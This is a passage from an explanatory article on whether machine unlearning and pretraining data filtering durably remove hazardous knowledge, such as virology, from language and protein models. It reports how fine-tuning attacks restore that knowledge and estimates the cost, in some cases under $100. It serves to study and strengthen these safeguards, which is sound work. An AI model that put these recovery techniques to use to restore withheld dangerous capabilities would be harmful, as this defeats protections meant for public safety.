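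In practice, unlearning a fact mostly changes representations that it shares with similar facts. The update to a weight is the product of the incoming activation and the gradient, a signal that runs backwards through the network and indicates how each output should change. Just before the answer, the activations for "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Spain is" are nearly identical, so the updates for the two facts overlap. By comparing these updates, Sondej and Yang estimate that unlearning Paris weakens "Madrid" 84% as much as it weakens "Paris". Because of this overlap, an attacker who trains the model on Madrid repairs most of what the two facts share, which also restores Paris. This would explain Deeb and Roger's finding that training on some facts restored others that had no logical connection to them.

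If fine-tuning restores knowledge by repairing shared damage, unlearning that causes no such damage should last. Sondej and Yang tested this with 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same attack. In each run, they recorded how far accuracy had fallen by the time the model's loss on retained text had risen by 0.1%, then continued unlearning. The attack undid only the progress made after that point. Deeb and Roger had tolerated damage of up to 5%, about fifty times as much. The 0.1% threshold is only an empirical observation, which Sondej and Yang found by trial and error.

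### Dominant and minor directions

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) give a more mathematical version of this account. They recorded the activations of Llama 3.1 8B on the forget set and applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. A few dominant directions accounted for the vast majority of the variation, and many minor ones accounted for the rest. Roughly, the dominant directions represent what many texts in the set have in common, and the minor ones represent what is particular to each.

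The researchers then tracked how far the activations moved along each direction. Gradient ascent moved them most along the dominant directions and barely along the minor ones. A relearning attack often reversed more than 90% of the change along the dominant directions, but much less of the change along the minor ones. Other unlearning methods showed the same pattern.

They derive both results from a simplified model of training. After T steps of fine-tuning, the share of the change that has been undone along direction k is approximately

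$$R_k \approx 1 - \exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T),$$

where σ_k² is the variance of the activations along that direction and c is a constant. Suppose a dominant direction has 100 times the variance of a minor one. By the time fine-tuning has reversed 90% of the change along the dominant direction, it has reversed about 2% along the minor one, and it would need 100 times as many steps to catch up. Unlearning therefore makes most of its changes exactly where an attacker can reverse them most cheaply.

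The derivation treats the network as approximately linear, which holds only for small changes. It also assumes that the attacker's text has the same dominant directions as the forget set. General biology papers probably meet this condition when the forget set covers hazardous biology, but an article about a football club may not. If so, the theory would also help explain why WikiText failed to restore biology knowledge in Dang's experiments.

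### Unlearning only what is specific to the fact

Sondej and Yang's method, collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR), removes the shared parts from each update. CIR records the incoming activations and gradients on the forget set for every block of neurons it trains. It finds the mean and leading principal components of each, using 24 components for the activations and 36 for the gradients, and subtracts them. It then computes the weight update from what remains, and repeats the analysis after each pass through the data.

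Training the model to give the answer's token a lower score stopped it from recalling the answer, but not from recognising it among four options. Sondej and Yang therefore use an objective called MLP breaking, which trains each block until its output on forget-set text no longer points in the same direction as before. They stop training once the loss on WikiText has risen by 0.1%.

In the relearning test, which follows Deeb and Roger, the model is trained for 100 passes on four fifths of the facts and then questioned on the remaining fifth. The drop in accuracy that remained was more than 30 times as large as with circuit breaking, an earlier method that also scrambles a model's internal processing of the topic. Unlearning took less than three seconds of GPU time per fact. The ratio is large partly because circuit breaking had so little lasting effect. Accuracy can fall only about 40 points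 before it reaches the level of guessing, so the drop that remained with circuit breaking must have been at most a little over one point, and almost any lasting effect would look large beside that. The test sets are also small, with about 22 of the 112 biology questions and 33 of the 165 security questions.

Xiao and colleagues apply a similar idea to the objective. Their minor component unlearning (MCU) finds the mean and leading components of the original model's activations on the forget set, and subtracts them before the program measures how far unlearning has progressed. With RMU, for instance, only the remaining part of the activations has to approach the random vector, so a change along a dominant direction no longer counts as progress. They ran Deeb and Roger's test on Llama 3.1 8B, with these results for MLP breaking:

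| Method | Security, after unlearning | Security, after fine-tuning | Biology, after unlearning | Biology, after fine-tuning | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | – | 64.0% | – | 65.1% |
| MLP breaking alone | 27.3% | 55.8% | 29.9% | 58.8% | 58.7–61.8% |
| With MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% | 29.1% | 57.5% | 60.3–60.4% |
| With CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 22.1% | 29.7% | 64.8–65.0% |
| With CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 22.8% | 26.4% | 64.5–64.7% |

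Most of the protection comes from CIR. MCU alone barely slowed the attack, and when combined with RMU on the security questions, it also lowered MMLU from 52.8% to 49.3%. CIR and MCU together held security accuracy to 31.6% after fine-tuning, so the attack recovered about 18% of the lost accuracy, compared with 94% for MLP breaking alone. General-knowledge accuracy fell by less than a point.

Xiao and colleagues emphasise that the attack raised accuracy on the security questions by 17.0 points with CIR alone but only 5.7 with both methods. That comparison overstates MCU's benefit, because the CIR model started at 20.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing, and part of its rise only brought it back to that level. The final scores, 37.2% with CIR alone and 31.6% with both methods, are a fairer measure.

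Another experiment, which removed 32 directions from the objective and varied which ones, supports the theory itself. Removing the dominant directions gave the 31.6% above, while removing intermediate or random ones gave 36.9% and 37.6%, about the same as CIR without MCU. The biology results are less consistent. Removing only two directions made the model easier to attack than CIR alone, at 36.7%, while removing four lowered the figure to 24.3%. Such large swings suggest that differences of a few points in biology mean little. Adding MCU to CIR also narrowed the gap in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B.

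### Training gently for longer

CIR limits shared damage by filtering each update and stopping early. JensUn, a method from Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, limits it by starting gently, which allows the training to go on for longer. On forget-set questions, the model learns to answer "No idea". On retain-set questions, it learns to reproduce the original model's probabilities. JensUn measures both with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two probability distributions P and Q with their average M:

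$$\text{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M).$$

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the more common measure of how far one distribution is from another. The choice between KL and JensUn matters most at the start of training, when the model gives "No idea" a tiny probability q. Training with the KL divergence pushes the model with a strength of 2(1 − q), while JensUn pushes it with a strength of q(1 − q) log((1 + q)/q). If q is 0.001, the strength is 2.0 for KL and 0.007 for JensUn. The retain set has no effect at this point, because the model still matches the original exactly. The KL version therefore does its worst damage before the retain set starts to protect the model, and in the researchers' runs the quality of the responses never recovered.

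Singh and colleagues tested the method on 100 questions about five lesser-known historical subjects, such as the Cod Wars between Britain and Iceland. The model, Llama 3.2 3B, had to write its answers. A fact counted as forgotten only if the model failed on all 15 rewordings of the question, with and without other solved questions in the prompt. By this strict measure the original model knew 76% of the facts. The researchers then fine-tuned the unlearned models on unrelated data or on the retain set, which covers the same five subjects:

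| Method, after 400 unlearning steps | Facts known before fine-tuning | After unrelated data | After the retain set | Response quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 1% | 48% | 53% | 0.15 |
| KL divergence | 2% | 43% | 51% | 0.38 |
| RMU | 11% | 14% | 23% | 0.36 |
| JensUn | 1% | 3% | 3% | 0.53 |

Response quality is the share of comparisons in which a judging model chose the unlearned model over the original, so 0.5 means they are equally good. The length of unlearning mattered a lot. A JensUn model with only 200 steps of unlearning regained 23% of the facts from the retain set. It lost about two points on MMLU and four on retained facts.

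In a harder test, the researchers fine-tuned the model on part of the forget set. After fine-tuning on two of the five subjects, the model could recall 5% of the facts about the other three, and five times as much fine-tuning raised this only to 15%. When the researchers removed only the model's knowledge of the Salem witch trials and fine-tuned on up to half of the questions, at most one of the remaining answers returned.

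These are the strongest relearning results for a method that leaves the model pleasant to use. But the test may be easy, since RMU looks fairly robust here, even though it lost nearly all of its effect after fine-tuning on ten biology samples in the experiments of Łucki's group. This could be because the test counts only written answers. Hu's group found that a fine-tuned RMU model could pick out right answers it could not write, and JensUn might leave knowledge in the same state. Comparing the probabilities of the answer texts, as Shone and Dunlap did, would help show whether it does.

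More knowledge can also survive when researchers try to remove more at once. On a benchmark about famous people, the model could still answer 6.1% of questions after researchers made it unlearn 10 people at once, and 16.9% after they made it unlearn 20.

### How far the weights have moved

Siddiqui and colleagues looked at the weights themselves. In their image classifiers, two properties predicted which unlearned models would resist relearning. One is the distance between the original weights and the unlearned ones, meaning the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. The other is linear mode connectivity. To measure it, a researcher mixes the two sets of weights in varying proportions,

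$$\theta(t) = (1-t)\,\theta_{\text{original}} + t\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}},$$

and checks the model's performance as t goes from 0 to 1. If performance stays good all the way, the two models lie in the same valley, and fine-tuning can slide from one to the other. If it collapses in between, a ridge separates them.

In the port authority example, unlearning changed one number out of millions, so the unlearned model's weights are nearly identical to the original's. A model retrained without the facts would differ in almost every weight. Siddiqui and colleagues used this difference to develop a new class of methods based on weight-space regularization, which adds a term to the training objective that encourages the unlearned weights to move away from the original ones. Among the methods they compared, these resisted relearning best. Whether this result carries over to language models is again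 uncertain.

Distance cannot be the whole explanation. Swapping neurons within a layer, together with their connections, moves the weights a long way, but the model behaves exactly the same and would be just as easy to retrain. Distance probably works as a predictor because ordinary training rarely moves the weights far without changing how the model works internally.

*BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) illustrates the danger of staying close to the original model. The method freezes the original weights and trains only a small set of added ones, about 0.2% of the total in a model with 7 billion weights. Training alternates between several steps that repair performance on the retain set and one forgetting step, which makes the model's next-token probabilities more even and skips tokens for which they are already even enough. A penalty on damage to retained knowledge grows quickly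 after each violation and relaxes slowly.

BLADE scores very well on ordinary measures of forgetting. On TOFU's smallest forget set, it cut the average probability of the forgotten answers to 0.002 with no loss in general usefulness compared with a model retrained without the forgotten authors. It held up well against reworded questions and jailbreak prompts. But Toufikuzzaman and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning on the forget set weakened the protection. They suspect that BLADE's training moves the model just far enough to remove the traces of the forgotten text, with no margin of safety.

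That result alone could reflect new learning, but two other details suggest that the knowledge survives. The original weights are still there under the added ones, so switching the added ones off restores the original model, which the researchers consider a practical advantage. Also, the retrained model, which never learned the forgotten answers, still gave them an average probability of 0.166 because some are easy to guess. The unlearned model gave them only 0.002, which looks as if the knowledge was suppressed rather than removed.

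Letting BLADE change all the weights did not solve the problem. In a test on the Harry Potter books, this version removed the targeted knowledge even more thoroughly, but its score on retained knowledge fell from 0.658 to 0.306.

### Copying the behaviour into a new network

Distillation departs furthest from the original weights because a developer trains a new model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of an existing one, the teacher. If the teacher has undergone unlearning, the student learns only from outputs that lack the removed knowledge.

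Lee, Foote and colleagues tested this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025). They pretrained one model on all the data and another, the oracle, on data without the unwanted material. They then trained two students to imitate the oracle, which was an ideal teacher because it had never learned that material. One student started from the first model's weights, and the other from random weights.

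Both students, which differed only in their starting weights, ended up almost indistinguishable from the oracle in their outputs. When the researchers fine-tuned them on the unwanted material, the student with inherited weights recovered the ability rapidly, while the student with random weights learned it about as slowly as the oracle did. This shows that a model's behaviour does not reveal what it has stored.

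It also shows the limits of improving the unlearning objective. The outputs of a model that never learned the material are close to an ideal training target, but training towards them still left the ability in place.

In practice, developers can unlearn with any method that changes the model's behaviour well enough, then distil the result into a fresh network. A variant that needs less computing power heavily damages the unlearned model's weights and uses distillation to restore the useful behaviour, but too little damage leaves the old structure intact. The main drawback of distillation is the computing power it requires, because the student network must learn everything else again. The student also loses any general ability it fails to copy. Developers already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, so the extra computing may be modest for some products.

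These results may mean that lasting removal requires nearly as much compute as retraining, because a model's knowledge and its general abilities depend on the same structure. CIR is the best evidence against that view, because it takes only three seconds per fact. However, CIR was tested on removing a few hundred specific facts, while the distilled student lacked a whole domain.

### Tests the strongest methods have yet to face

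The distinction between facts and domains applies to nearly all of this work. CIR's forget set consists of three simple sentences for each question, and JensUn's of questions and answers about five events. A developer who wants a model to know nothing about virology, or about how companies raise money, has no such list. The forget set would be a large body of documents, and many of its sentences would also teach things the model should keep. The neuron that supplies "John" for both a hacking tool and a Gospel is a small example. Anthropic raises the same concern about GRAM, its method for training a model with removable modules, saying that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge to separate cleanly.

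Other attacks do not involve fine-tuning. Quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory, can undo unlearning by accident. If unlearning moved a weight from 0.42 to 0.44, rounding to one decimal place gives 0.4 either way. Singh and colleagues found that JensUn withstood rounding to 8 and 4 bits. Xiao and colleagues leave both quantization and jailbreaks to future work, so the evidence for combining CIR and MCU is strong mainly for the attack the combination was designed to resist.

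Larger models are also untested, since none of these language-model experiments used a model with more than about 9 billion weights. A larger model may store a fact in more places, which would give an attacker more to recover, or it may store facts more separately, which would make them easier to remove.

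## Fine-tuning models trained on filtered data

A filtered model has no hidden knowledge to uncover, so fine-tuning it on harmless text should not teach it what was withheld. An attacker should need a substantial amount of the withheld material. Experiments support both expectations, but they also show that training on that much material can be cheap. Researchers estimated that the training run costs less than $100 for models with 3 and 7 billion weights.

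### Harmless text has no effect

A test with WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, shows the clearest contrast between filtering and unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on it for about as long as in their main attack. The filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not change, but unfiltered models protected by circuit breaking quickly lost that protection.

Dang's group had found no such effect from WikiText in much shorter runs on unlearned models. The longer runs show that unrelated text can undo at least some protections added after pretraining. A company that lets customers fine-tune a filtered model on their own invoices or contracts has less reason to worry that the fine-tuning will accidentally restore the withheld knowledge.

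### 305 million tokens of biology

O'Brien and colleagues compared two filtered models with an unfiltered one. Both filters removed every flagged document from the first 500 billion training tokens. They differed only in the last 50 billion, a phase in which developers favour high-quality text. In that phase, the strong filter still removed every flagged document, 9.36% of the total, while the weak filter let a classifier readmit some of them and so removed 4.96%.

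Neither filter noticeably reduced general ability. On the stricter biology test, which never shows the options together, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance.

The researchers attacked each model by fine-tuning it for two passes through the biology documents from which they had drawn their keywords. They ran the attack four times on each model, twice updating all the weights and twice using LoRA. The filtered models resisted the attack more than ten times as long as models with the best post-training safeguards. Mixing WikiText into the biology documents did not make the attack stronger.

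O'Brien and colleagues describe this result as resistance for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, while *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) cites it as showing that recovery takes up to 10,000 steps. The figure of 305 million tokens is a lower bound on the number needed for recovery if the filtered models were still behind at the end, and an upper bound if they had caught up.

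The distinction matters less than it seems because the attack stopped after two passes through the documents and could easily have continued. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands, and that a few thousand more would add very little cost.

A higher score after such an attack also does not always mean the model has learned more facts. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to rewrite the biology papers with false content, hoping that training on them would make the filtered models harder to attack. Fine-tuning on the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores instead. False papers should not teach correct answers, so the researchers suspect that exposure to biology made the models better at exploiting shortcuts in the questions.

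The protection may also be limited to precise knowledge. In other experiments, filtering out toxic text did not reliably make models harder to attack, and sometimes made them easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that facts about viruses come from a small subset of documents, while a tendency to be rude or to comply with harmful requests does not depend on precise knowledge.

### Filtering single tokens

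Removing whole documents is imprecise. If an article about a footballer contains one paragraph on knee surgery, a filter for medicine must either drop the whole article or keep that paragraph. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights on educational web pages. In the documents that a document-level classifier flagged, about half the tokens were not medical, and only 23% of all documents contained no medical tokens.

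The experiments used two versions of filtering. With loss masking, the model reads medical tokens as part of the surrounding text but is not trained to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees the original token.

Rathi and Radford measured the effect using loss, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. The largest model trained with removal predicted medical papers only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. When asked how adults catch botulism, the model trained with loss masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

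The figure of 7,000 describes how little the model knows before an attack, not how much later training it would need to catch up. To measure that, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each model on medical papers until its loss matched that of the unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion weights, the cost compared with RMU, the unlearning method, was as follows:

| Safeguard | Tokens needed, relative to RMU |
|---|---|
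| RMU | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 |
| Token filtering, loss masking | 3 |
| Token filtering, removal | 13 |

Document filtering looks surprisingly weak here, given that O'Brien and colleagues found it had a more than tenfold advantage over post-training safeguards. This is probably partly because the comparison measures how long a model takes to match the unfiltered model exactly. RMU disrupts a model so much that its loss on medical text starts about three times as high as after token removal. Fine-tuning removes most of that excess within a few steps, but an exact match takes longer. An attacker may get useful answers well before then, so the comparison probably understates how much sooner an RMU model becomes useful than a filtered one.

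Fine-tuning can also add protection to a filtered model. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions while answering ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing ordinary questions notably more often. The document-filtered model had trouble distinguishing medical questions from ordinary ones.

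However, when the researchers flipped some of the classifier's labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A filter switched on 40% of the way through training was about a tenth as effective as one that ran from the start.

### Knowledge in removable parts

If filtering always misses some unwanted text, a developer can try to control where the model stores what it learns from that text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, do this with selective gradient masking, which reserves a small part of each layer for the unwanted subject. In their main experiment, they reserved one of 32 attention heads (the units that move information between tokens) and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer.

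When the model trains on text labelled as unwanted, it uses the whole network to predict the next token, but training updates only the reserved weights. On text labelled as safe, the training program sets the reserved weights to zero, so the rest of the network learns to predict the text without them. On unlabelled text, training updates all the weights as usual. After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero.

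The method still works when some text is unlabelled, because the reserved weights specialise. Once they have learned some biology from labelled articles, they also respond most strongly to biology in unlabelled ones, so most of the new learning happens in them. Shilov and colleagues tested this by trying to remove Spanish from a small bilingual model while leaving 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. The rest of the network learned about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish. If a filter had missed the same text, the model could have learned from all of it.

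For a more realistic test, they trained a model of 254 million weights on 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia and removed biology. They then fine-tuned it on an equal mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as a model trained on everything:

| Method | Biology tokens needed for recovery |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Filter that removes biology articles | 85 million |
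| Filter that also removes medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

Biology made up 3.7% of the original text, or about 137 million tokens. The filtered models therefore needed more than 60% as much biology text as the unfiltered model was pretrained on, which makes this one of the strongest results in favor of filtering.

Selective masking tied with the stricter filter, but this result needs some caution because masking also made the model slightly worse at general text. When the researchers compared the masked model with filtered models of the same general ability, whose training they had stopped early, it matched the weaker filter. Masking's main advantage over the stricter filter is that it keeps more knowledge of medicine and chemistry.

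GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules, extends the idea to several subjects at once. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add a small module for each subject to every layer of the network. The output of a layer is

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

where E₁ is the general-purpose part and each other E is a module. The switch m is 1 if a part is on and 0 if it is off, and the general part always stays on. On virology text, the virology module works alongside the general part and always learns. The general part learns from only some of this text, about half of it in the main experiment. On general text, the program sometimes turns on a random module, so that the general part learns to work with or without it.

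The main experiment used models with 800 million weights and covered four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Turning off a module removed its subject about as well as filtering did. One training run therefore replaced the five that filtering needed to produce models with five different sets of knowledge. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* lists 16 possible configurations, since each of the four modules can be on or off. The company has not used GRAM in any production model.

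Roland and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens from the missing subject. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did, while fine-tuning mostly reversed MaxEnt, an unlearning method that makes a model's predictions on forget-set text as uncertain as possible. The attack was light, using about 1/600 as many tokens as the one on O'Brien's models. The researchers expect even filtered models to partly recover the missing knowledge if the attacker has much more data.

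GRAM was clearly better than filtering at removing unwanted knowledge when half the training text had no labels. Roland and colleagues scored each model by the fraction of the unfiltered model's training needed to reach the same loss. A lower score on the unwanted subjects means better removal. GRAM scored 0.60 and filtering scored 0.85, because the filter let all the unlabelled virology through.

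In another method from the same experiments, the researchers trained a model on general text only, then used LoRA to teach it each subject. With only about 40 million tokens per subject, the model did about as well on the added subject as one that had seen the same text throughout pretraining. This helps a developer who wants to serve virologists, but an attacker with the same text could presumably do something similar.

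Developers also have to keep attackers from accessing the modules, because turning a GRAM module back on completely restores the model's knowledge of the subject without any training. A developer who publishes the weights must delete the modules first, while one who runs the model on its own servers can keep them for trusted users.

### The price of a training run

Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, set out to measure how much money it costs to recover the removed knowledge. They studied protein language models, which are trained on chains of amino acids instead of words and learn by predicting hidden amino acids. Biologists use them to estimate how a mutation will change a protein. Developers usually publish the models' weights, and some have removed viral data from training to make their models less useful for designing dangerous viruses.

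The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, all on 315 billion tokens. Their strictest filter removed every viral protein and its close relatives, 4.8% of the entries in the database. This filter made the models, especially the biggest ones, worse at predicting viral proteins but barely affected their predictions of other proteins. The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on viral sequences and counted a model as recovered once it matched an unfiltered one of the same size.

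Models of every size recovered after fine-tuning. The most expensive case was the model with 3 billion weights, on a group made up of unclassified viruses and viruses that infect bacteria. Recovery there took 14 to 24 exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations), or $47 to $79 at $4 an hour for an H100, a common AI processor. Recovering the ability to predict the effects of viral mutations took 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOPs, or about $16 to $24 at the same rate.

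The viruses of most concern may take even less compute to relearn. At 650 million weights, recovering predictions for a group of dangerous pathogens took 1.2 to 1.7 exaFLOPs, compared with 4.1 to 4.6 for the bacterial and unclassified viruses. Predictions for influenza A and a group of other human viruses had recovered by the researchers' first check. That second group is mostly retroviruses, which may be easy to learn, since the unfiltered models predicted them better than any other family.

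The recovered model also closely matched the unfiltered one after the researchers trained both on laboratory measurements of mutations. Their scores on new viral proteins differed by only 0.001 on a correlation scale where 1 is perfect. The recovered model's predictions for non-viral proteins became slightly worse.

In another run, the researchers fine-tuned a filtered model on laboratory measurements from non-viral proteins only, and its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214. This closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's score before fine-tuning, but the same training also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed 0.091 ahead. The filtered model had apparently become better at the task while still lacking what viral sequences would have taught it.

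Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that one fine-tuning run against O'Brien's models costs about $50. O'Brien and colleagues reported 17 hours on two H200 processors, which Maiwald and colleagues take as the total for four runs. A single run that changes all the weights would then take close to 10 processor-hours, at $5 per processor-hour. If each run took 17 hours, it would cost about $170.

The lower figure fits the amount of computation better. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so 305 million tokens and 6.9 billion weights come to about 13 exaFLOPs. One H200 running at a third of its top speed would need about 11 hours.

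Neither estimate includes the cost of finding the right text. O'Brien and colleagues consider finding it the more serious obstacle, because WMDP cost more than $200,000 to make and a truly dangerous collection could be harder to assemble. The attack probably costs less than that, though, because much of the effort behind WMDP went into writing expert questions, and the attack used only the documents, which include published biology papers.

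Most of the protein data is already public. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may need to restrict access to the models or to the data itself. They are somewhat encouraged that their models did not learn one virus family well from the others, so withholding a family's sequences could keep models from learning at least that family well.

### Do larger models recover more easily?

Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining compute to recover the filtered knowledge, while Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed a larger share of their pretraining tokens. For a given model, the share is about the same whether it is measured in compute or tokens, because each token takes about as much compute in fine-tuning as in pretraining. Taken at face value, Rathi and Radford's result implies that filtering will become less effective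 as models grow, while Maiwald and colleagues' result implies that it will become more effective.

Much of the conflict comes from the denominator. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more text, following the common rule of about 20 tokens per weight. Their budgets therefore grew about thirtyfold, from 1.2 billion tokens for the smallest model to some 36 billion for the largest. Maiwald and colleagues used 315 billion tokens at every size. An invented example shows how the same recovery costs can produce opposite trends:

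| | 100 million weights | 10 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens needed for recovery | 10 million | 100 million |
| Share of a budget of 20 tokens per weight | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Share of a fixed budget of 300 billion tokens | 0.003% | 0.03% |

In both cases the larger model needs ten times as many tokens. Rathi and Radford's result is compatible with this. For the larger model to need fewer tokens, the share would have had to drop by more than a factor of thirty.

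The protein result is also less certain at the largest sizes than the general statement suggests. The researchers used 262,144 tokens per fine-tuning step and usually scored the models every 500 steps, which makes it possible to convert their compute figures for the most expensive virus group into approximate tokens:

| Weights | Compute for recovery | Approximate tokens | Share of pretraining tokens |
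|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | Under 0.04 exaFLOPs | Up to 0.13 billion | Up to 0.04% |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs | 0.26–0.39 billion | 0.08–0.12% |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs | 0.92–1.05 billion | 0.29–0.33% |
| 3 billion | 14–24 exaFLOPs | 0.79–1.31 billion | 0.25–0.42% |

The share clearly rises with model size up to 650 million weights. Between 650 million and 3 billion the ranges overlap, so it may keep rising, level off or fall slightly. Each size also had only one training run.

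Other differences between the studies could matter too. The protein models all trained on the same 315 billion tokens, which is about 39,000 tokens per weight for the smallest model and 105 for the largest. A very small model can learn little about viruses however long it trains, so the unfiltered version is only slightly better than the filtered one, and fine-tuning closes the gap almost at once. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models learned more from each fine-tuning step but still needed more steps to catch up, because the gap was wider.

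Both studies defined recovery similarly, as a filtered model matching an unfiltered one of the same size. But Rathi and Radford chose the learning rate that let each model recover soonest, and they fine-tuned on medical papers, although they had filtered web pages. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned on sequences from the virus families they had removed and measured each group of viruses separately. Text and proteins may also behave differently.

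The GRAM experiments add a third set of results, for models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. Roland and colleagues attacked models of every size with the same half a million tokens, and the attack restored less knowledge in larger models, whether they were trained with filtering or GRAM. The amount of text on a withheld subject also grew with model size, so half a million tokens was about 20% of that text for the smallest model and about 0.2% for the largest. Because the experiments tested only a fixed amount of text, they don't show how much full recovery would take.

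An attacker pays for computing time, so the total cost matters more than the share. That cost rises with model size even for the same number of tokens, because each token passes through more weights. Between 650 million and 3 billion weights, the compute needed to restore the protein models grew three- to sixfold, roughly in line with the 4.6-fold increase in size. If this continued, restoring a model with 300 billion weights would cost about $5,000 to $8,000, though this is a long extrapolation from only two sizes. Such a sum would deter a casual user more than a company or a well-funded group.

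## Why withheld skills are learned cheaply later

A filtered model learns a withheld skill quickly partly because it already knows the language, or the rules of the game, that the skill builds on. Marosi and Antal found that the model has often also learned much of the skill itself from the text left after filtering.

### Withholding a skill and returning it

A model's targets are the tokens it trains to predict. Marosi and Antal withheld skills by removing targets while leaving the text in place. In chess, for example, they found every position in which a king is in check, meaning under attack, and left the player's reply out of the training loss. Rathi and Radford also removed targets but kept the text when they applied loss masking to medical text.

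After training a model like this, the researchers put the targets back and continued training. They measured how many tokens the model needed to reach a set level of skill, as a share of the tokens needed when training from scratch. In chess, that level was a 60% probability on legal moves when in check.

A model that has trained for longer tends to be better at everything, which could hide the effect of withholding the targets. The researchers therefore compared models with the same background loss, the error in predicting everything except the withheld targets. They used models of up to 7 billion weights and data from chess, the board game Othello, nested brackets, molecules written as text, and web pages.

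Developers usually filter out whole documents rather than individual targets. In chess, discarding games that contain a check delayed the skill 78% to 87% as much as removing targets did, when both methods left the same share of targets.

### How much the rest of the text teaches

Suppose training keeps a share f of a skill's targets, so that f = 1 is ordinary training and f = 0 withholds all of them. In chess, the targets for positions in check always show legal moves. They make legal moves more probable and add nothing to moves that leave the king under attack. The odds of a legal move, meaning its probability divided by that of a move that leaves the king under attack, should then rise in a straight line with f:

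$$\text{odds}(f) = f\cdot\text{odds}(1) + (1-f)\cdot\text{odds}(0).$$

Corpus support, written τ, measures what the rest of the text teaches in the same units as f. If τ is 0.15, the rest of the text has taught the model as much as 15% of the skill's own targets would add. Formally, odds(0)/odds(1) = τ/(1 + τ). Substituting this into the equation gives the change in log odds, compared with a model that kept every target:

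$$\ln\left(\frac{f+\tau}{1+\tau}\right).$$

For a worked example, take a single chess position in which a fully trained model gives legal moves a probability of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1:

| Share of targets kept (f) | Corpus support (τ) | Odds multiplied by | Probability of a legal move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | 1 | 90% |
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.130 | 54% |
| 0 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 12% |
| 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.157 | 58% |
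| 0.03 | 0.015 | 0.044 | 29% |

The two values of τ are close to those that Marosi and Antal measured in their weaker and stronger chess models. In the experiments, a model without the targets slowly improved as it trained. It may seem to get worse in the table because the table holds the fully trained model at 90%. As background loss fell from 2.8 to 1.85, the odds of a legal move grew 1.5-fold for the model without the targets and fivefold for the fully trained model, so the gap widened.

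The example also shows why a filter that misses some targets matters more in a stronger model. Missing 3% of the targets raises the probability by 4 points when τ is 0.15, but by 17 points when τ is 0.015.

These percentages illustrate a single position. Some positions are much easier than others, and the average over thousands of positions shifts only about 0.6 times as far in log odds.

For two skills, the relation held without any fitting. The researchers measured τ from one model with all the targets and one with none, then predicted the scores of models that had kept some of the targets. For replies to check, the predictions for 15 small models were off by 0.039 units of log odds, or about one percentage point near 50%. For the capitals of countries in models with 7 billion weights, they were off by 0.14, less than half the difference between two training runs with different starting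 weights and data order.

Skills in Othello, molecules, brackets and English grammar followed the same curve only after the researchers fitted an extra parameter. Without it, the errors ranged from 0.26 to 1.7, and an error of 1.7 can turn a predicted 50% into 85%. The formula therefore describes two skills well and the others only roughly.

Corpus support comes partly from closely related material. A chess player who is not in check must still avoid moves that expose the king. When the researchers also removed the targets for those positions, corpus support for answering check fell by 63%. Removing random groups of positions lowered it by 19% or 33%, roughly in proportion to the size of the group. A developer could presumably lower corpus support by filtering neighbouring subjects too, but this would also remove useful knowledge.

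### Chess without checks

When replies to check are excluded only as training targets, models still read many of them as context. For a stricter test, Marosi and Antal trained chess models only on games without a check, about 9% of their collection. They then gave the models new games up to the first check.

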